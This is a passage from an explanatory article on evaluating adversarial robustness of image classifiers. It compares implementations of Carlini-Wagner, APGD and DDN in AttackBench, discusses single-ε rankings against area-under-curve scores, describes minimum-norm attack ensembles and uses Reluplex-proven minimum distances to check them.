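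Part of the reason is how the programs use their queries. Cinà and colleagues found that some code computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one is enough. ART's query counts fit this pattern. On the adversarially trained network, it made 476 forward and 1,523 backward passes, while Foolbox made 771 of each. TorchAttacks made only 553 of each, which is consistent with a single run at a fixed c.

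The index seems too high for versions that often fail. When Cinà and colleagues ran TorchAttacks' APGD in batches on the adversarially trained network, it stopped after one forward pass and never computed a gradient. Its 7.6% success rate presumably counts images that the network already misclassified. By the formula it should score 0, but the paper lists 70.9% under ℓ2. ART's Carlini-Wagner scored lower than that, even though it broke 61.2% of the images. For these versions, the success rate is a better guide than the index.

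The ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner does worse still, averaging about 63% on CIFAR-10 in both libraries that include it, no better than the fast gradient sign method with a search over ε. AdvLib's version scored 94.9% on the adversarially trained network but 0.6% on another, where it fooled the network on every image, but only with large perturbations. The original ℓ∞ attack needs many successive searches, so a limit of 2,000 queries puts it at a serious disadvantage, and these scores are weak evidence of how well it performs with its full budget. None of the benchmark's six ℓ0 implementations is Carlini-Wagner.

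### What a paper has to report

APGD has the same problem, although it is supposed to need no tuning. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the original implementation scored 90.9% and ART's about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which is one in the original and five in ART. Five starts use up the queries before the search reaches small values of ε. With a single ε and enough time, the extra starts would probably make the attack stronger, so ART's low score reflects a default that suits this test badly.

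On ImageNet, the original program did worse than AdvLib's version, scoring 36.2% against 95.9% under ℓ2 and 39.1% against 97.0% under ℓ∞. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used the DLR loss. The difference in loss may explain much of the gap, since other experiments also show cross-entropy falling further behind on datasets with more classes. But on the five CIFAR-10 networks under ℓ∞, the original did slightly better, averaging 97.5% against AdvLib's 96.2%. Confirming the explanation would require a run that changed only the loss.

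Less visible choices also matter. TorchAttacks' APGD had no effect when run on batches, but was among the best attacks when it processed one image at a time. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, one labelled "NQ", probably because it skips rounding to 256 levels. The NQ version averages 92.9% on CIFAR-10, and the other averages 88.5%.

A paper that says only that a defence withstood "the Carlini-Wagner attack" therefore omits details that can change the result by tens of percentage points. Readers need to know the library and its version, the number of steps, whether the program searched for c, and the success rate without a distance limit. For APGD, they also need the loss and the number of starts. It makes more sense to check the code on a well-studied robust network, because success on an undefended one is not enough. ART's Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 99.5% of images with the undefended network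 but only 61.2% with the adversarially trained one.

The AttackBench researchers warn on the project's website that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. They don't estimate how many papers are affected, and the benchmark can't show this because careful authors may have changed the default settings.

### The objection to a single ε

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues applied this approach to the ranking of defences. They object that RobustBench and similar rankings compare models at a single ε, although two robustness curves can cross. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a network by Wang and colleagues keeps 71.1% accuracy, while one that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together keeps 58.9%. At larger budgets, Maini and colleagues' network is more accurate, and the area under its whole curve is slightly larger.

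Their results show a similar disagreement under ℓ∞, the most widely used norm. At 8/255, a network by Cui and colleagues leads one by Gowal and colleagues, 67.8% to 66.5%. But the area under the curve is about 5% larger for Gowal and colleagues' network, so the two curves must cross.

Scionis and colleagues also ran AutoAttack at ten values of ε and ranked the models at each. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places over this range. Under ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

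These counts probably exaggerate the problem for someone who uses a ranking near its standard ε. At very small ε, the order mostly follows accuracy on unmodified images. At very large ε, most models have close to zero accuracy, so a handful of the 1,000 test images can change their order. The CIFAR-10 group also mixes networks trained against different norms, whose curves are likely to fall at different rates.

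Scionis and colleagues propose ranking models by the area under the whole robustness curve, divided by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the most robust model in the group. This score, the Defense Optimality Index, does not require choosing ε, but it gives equal weight to every budget up to the largest distance on any image. For someone interested in changes of 8/255, the score therefore partly reflects much larger changes. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area does not show where on the curve a model is robust, and advise users to consider which part matters to them.

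### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

To draw the curves, Scionis and colleagues built an ensemble for each norm from a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. Six already existed: σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD. The seventh, APGD_min, is their adaptation of APGD.

APGD_min keeps APGD's gradient steps but chooses and adjusts the radius much as FMN does. The step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, APGD_min halves the step size and returns to the closest adversarial image found so far. One run therefore replaces the ten that AttackBench needed for APGD.

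A greedy procedure divides the queries among the attacks. It starts with an empty ensemble and tests every allowed way of giving one attack more queries. It selects the one that raises the average Attack Optimality Index most per added query, then repeats this until the budget runs out or no addition raises the index. Suppose 400 more queries for one attack would raise the index from 90% to 94%, and 100 more for another would raise it from 90% to 92%. The procedure selects the second, which gains twice as much per query.

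The selection favours attacks that complement each other. DDN, which leads under ℓ2 in AttackBench, gets no queries in the ℓ2 ensemble. The Carlini-Wagner attack isn't in the pool, so the study doesn't show whether it would have been selected. The DLR loss remains important. APGD_min can use either cross-entropy or the DLR loss, and the DLR version gets 4,300 of the 12,000 queries in the largest ℓ∞ ensemble, more than any other attack. ALMA, which also uses the DLR loss, gets a quarter of the queries under ℓ2.

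Scionis and colleagues built the ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query ensembles on those 13 models. "At least as strong" means the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack. The last two columns use only the standard ε for each norm and dataset.

| Norm | AutoAttack, average index | Ensemble, average index | At least as strong on the index | At least as strong at the standard ε | Average change in robust accuracy |
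|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The evidence for the ensemble is strongest under ℓ2, where it beats AutoAttack by both measures. Even its smallest version, with 4,000 queries, was at least as strong as AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 models. Under ℓ∞ the two measures rank the attacks differently, and AutoAttack is slightly stronger at the standard ε. AutoAttack also used fewer queries there, averaging at most 6,691 per image on any held-out model, but those queries measure robustness at only one point on the curve.

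The ℓ∞ advantage on the index is small enough that the measurement method may matter. AutoAttack gives no minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve is below one of these lines, the estimated area is too large and AutoAttack's index is too low. The error could go the other way where the curve is above the line. The comparison at the standard ε needs no interpolation, which makes the ℓ2 result more convincing than the ℓ∞ one.

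The choice of pool affects the attacks' scores more than their ranking. On a single network, the attack with the smaller area up to ε₀ always has the higher index, whatever the reference curve. But the ensemble's index of 99.6% means only that it comes close to the best its own pool could do with more queries. A nearby adversarial image that every attack in the pool misses has no effect on the index.

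This is a particular risk for defences that mask gradients, because all seven attacks use gradients. Scionis and colleagues say that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable steps. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

The larger ensembles extend the smaller ones, so additional queries can only lower a model's measured curve. Even if the ensembles don't beat AutoAttack, an evaluator can use them to reject a new model early, when its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. Scionis and colleagues give an example in which Maini and colleagues' network falls below Gowal and colleagues' at every ℓ∞ budget after 4,000 queries.

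### Comparison with proven minimum distances

An exact method can detect errors that all the attacks share. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues used Reluplex to measure the Carlini-Wagner attack's errors on a tiny MNIST network and an adversarially trained copy. On the adversarially trained copy, Reluplex finished 64 cases under ℓ1 and found adversarial examples with an average of 6.3% less distortion than the attack's, about half the improvement of roughly 12% under ℓ∞.

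When the Carlini-Wagner attack did badly on an image with one target class, it often did badly on that image with other targets too. For one image of a 9, the proven minimum distances were 21% to 47% shorter than the distances the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent initially moved away from the closest adversarial image for most of the targets.

This is a reason to be cautious about the new ensembles. Under ℓ∞, they use 8,800 of their 12,000 queries for random restarts and targeted runs. In the 2017 Reluplex experiment, random restarts helped little, and changing the target often led to the same kind of error. The ensembles also combine several algorithms, which may avoid some of these errors, but the experiment tested only one attack, so it doesn't show whether they do. A score of 99.6% is therefore compatible with distances that are 10% too long.

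An error of that size does not necessarily change robust accuracy much, because the effect at a given ε depends on how many images have their true minimum just below it.

The exact distances also show that adversarial training raised the average minimum distance but shortened the minimum in 7 of the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, by 12.8% on average. An evaluator who tested only a few images could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the defence.

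These results come from ten images and a network with about 20,000 weights. Reluplex finished only 6 of the 90 ℓ1 cases on the ordinary network, and the attack's error could differ in the other 84. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) credits later work by Tjeng and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues with making exact search more efficient. For the much larger networks in AttackBench and RobustBench, evaluators still estimate the minimum from the best attacks they have.
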